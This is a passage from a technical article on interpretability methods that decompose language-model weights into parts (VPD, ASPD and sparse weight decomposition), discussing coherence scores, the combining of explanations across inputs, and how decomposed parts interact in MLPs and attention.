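| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with a local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Bushnaq and colleagues found VPD's parts about as coherent as the latents of standard transcoders, but only when they ignored importances below 0.1. When Cao and colleagues used the same threshold, VPD stayed near chance on the two larger models. They suggest that the final output is too distant a training signal in a deep model, but adding a loss at the output of the matrix itself helped only a little, so this can't be the whole explanation. VPD also competes with Cao and colleagues' own method, and they tested it on single matrices, whereas VPD's designers decomposed a whole model.

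ASPD (activation-supported parameter decomposition) uses one sparse list both to rebuild an activation, as in an SAE, and to switch rank-one parts of the weights on or off, with one part per entry. The parts that are switched on have to reproduce the output of the weight matrix they belong to. In Qwen3 8B, removing the parts linked to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random parts, while for VPD the ratio was 0.9.

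However, ASPD drops the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues found that the losses for this requirement had mixed effects on VPD and generally made transcoders worse. Without it, ASPD can again choose composed parts because they are sparser. ASPD's good scores show that its parts are coherent and fairly easy to edit, but a "red square" part could score just as well in a network that reads colour and shape separately.

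*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) routes each weight matrix's computation through intermediate units with few connections on either side. The method already runs on a model with 27 billion parameters. One version needs only the weights, so its parts can't depend on how common red squares are in the data.

### Combining explanations

Bushnaq and colleagues have another reason for requiring free removability, which is that it should let us combine explanations of different inputs. Suppose the model needs parts 1 and 2 to close a bracket, and parts 2 and 3 to choose a pronoun. Part 3 is unneeded for the bracket, so it should make no difference there whether part 3 is on or off, and the same goes for part 1 and the pronoun. A model with parts 1, 2 and 3 should therefore do both tasks. In general, if $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sets of parts needed for inputs $x_1$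 and $x_2$,

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2).$$

We could in principle build up from single examples to an account of the whole model by adding more inputs. The lookup table of weights described earlier would fail here because its entries would interfere with each other when we switched them on together.

The formula holds only if the decomposition is robust enough, and Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether theirs is. They suggest that, in practice, it should survive the removals people are likely to make. For example, removing the parts used for biology should leave the model's behavior on other subjects unchanged. One could also test the formula directly by merging the parts needed for more and more inputs and checking whether the outputs stay the same.

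### What the importances leave out

A list of needed parts doesn't tell us how the model combines them. Suppose a part of one weight matrix writes "Michael", a part of another writes "Jordan", and a later neuron reads both. The parts that the neuron needs depend on what it computes:

| Later neuron | Michael Jordan | Michael Smith | David Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael AND Jordan | Both | Neither | Neither |
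| Michael OR Jordan | One of them | Michael | Jordan |
| Sum of the two | Both | Michael | Jordan |

For "Michael Jordan", an AND and a sum look the same. With an OR, we can remove either part but not both, so the method has to count one part as needed, and the choice is arbitrary.

The other two names probably won't distinguish an AND from a sum, because this neuron isn't the only thing that uses the parts. A model has many uses for a first name, so it will probably need the "Michael" part for "Michael Smith" in either case. A procedure from Bushnaq and colleagues could help by recalculating the importances for one prediction on one prompt. If we ran it on all three names with a prediction about basketball, the results for an AND should differ from those for a sum.

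They also made a first attempt to measure which parts interact inside an MLP. For two parts of the matrix that feeds the neurons, they multiplied how much the parts write to the same neurons by how often the model needs both at the same position, with large values. They scaled the result so that each part has an interaction of 1 with itself.

In the first layer, most pairs of parts scored far below 1. Many of the high-scoring pairs either combined parts that tend to be needed together, which a separate step had already grouped, or included one of a few parts that overlap with almost everything. This pattern is desirable because unrelated circuits would disturb each other if they interacted strongly. The second layer had many more interactions, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that its decomposition is partly faulty.

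These scores measure how much opportunity two parts have to interact. If two on/off parts always occur together and write equally to one neuron, they score 1 whether the neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which is an AND, or $\text{ReLU}(a + b)$, which only adds them. So the scores can help narrow down the pairs worth testing, but they can't identify an AND.

Attention scores are easier, because they are sums of products. Ignoring position, the score between a query activation $x_q$ and a key activation $x_k$ is

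$$\sum_{c,c'} (v_c \cdot x_q)\,(u_c \cdot u_{c'})\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_k),$$

where $c$ runs over the parts of the query matrix and $c'$ over those of the key matrix. The middle factor comes from the weights alone and gives the exact strength of each pair. In the second layer, one query part is active on forms of "to be" and one key part on the word "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is". Here the decomposition does describe the relation between the two parts, at least up to the softmax.

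For parts connected through neurons, we still have to run the model with combinations of parts removed. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for two MLP parts on a prompt where the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. Removing one part lowered the probability to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The effects nearly add in log-odds, where the separate removals lower the prediction by 1.86 and 1.32, which sum to 3.19 before rounding, and the joint removal lowers it by 3.22. In probabilities, the same results look like a partial conjunction, because the mixed difference is $0.547 - 0.158 - 0.243 + 0.046 = 0.19$.
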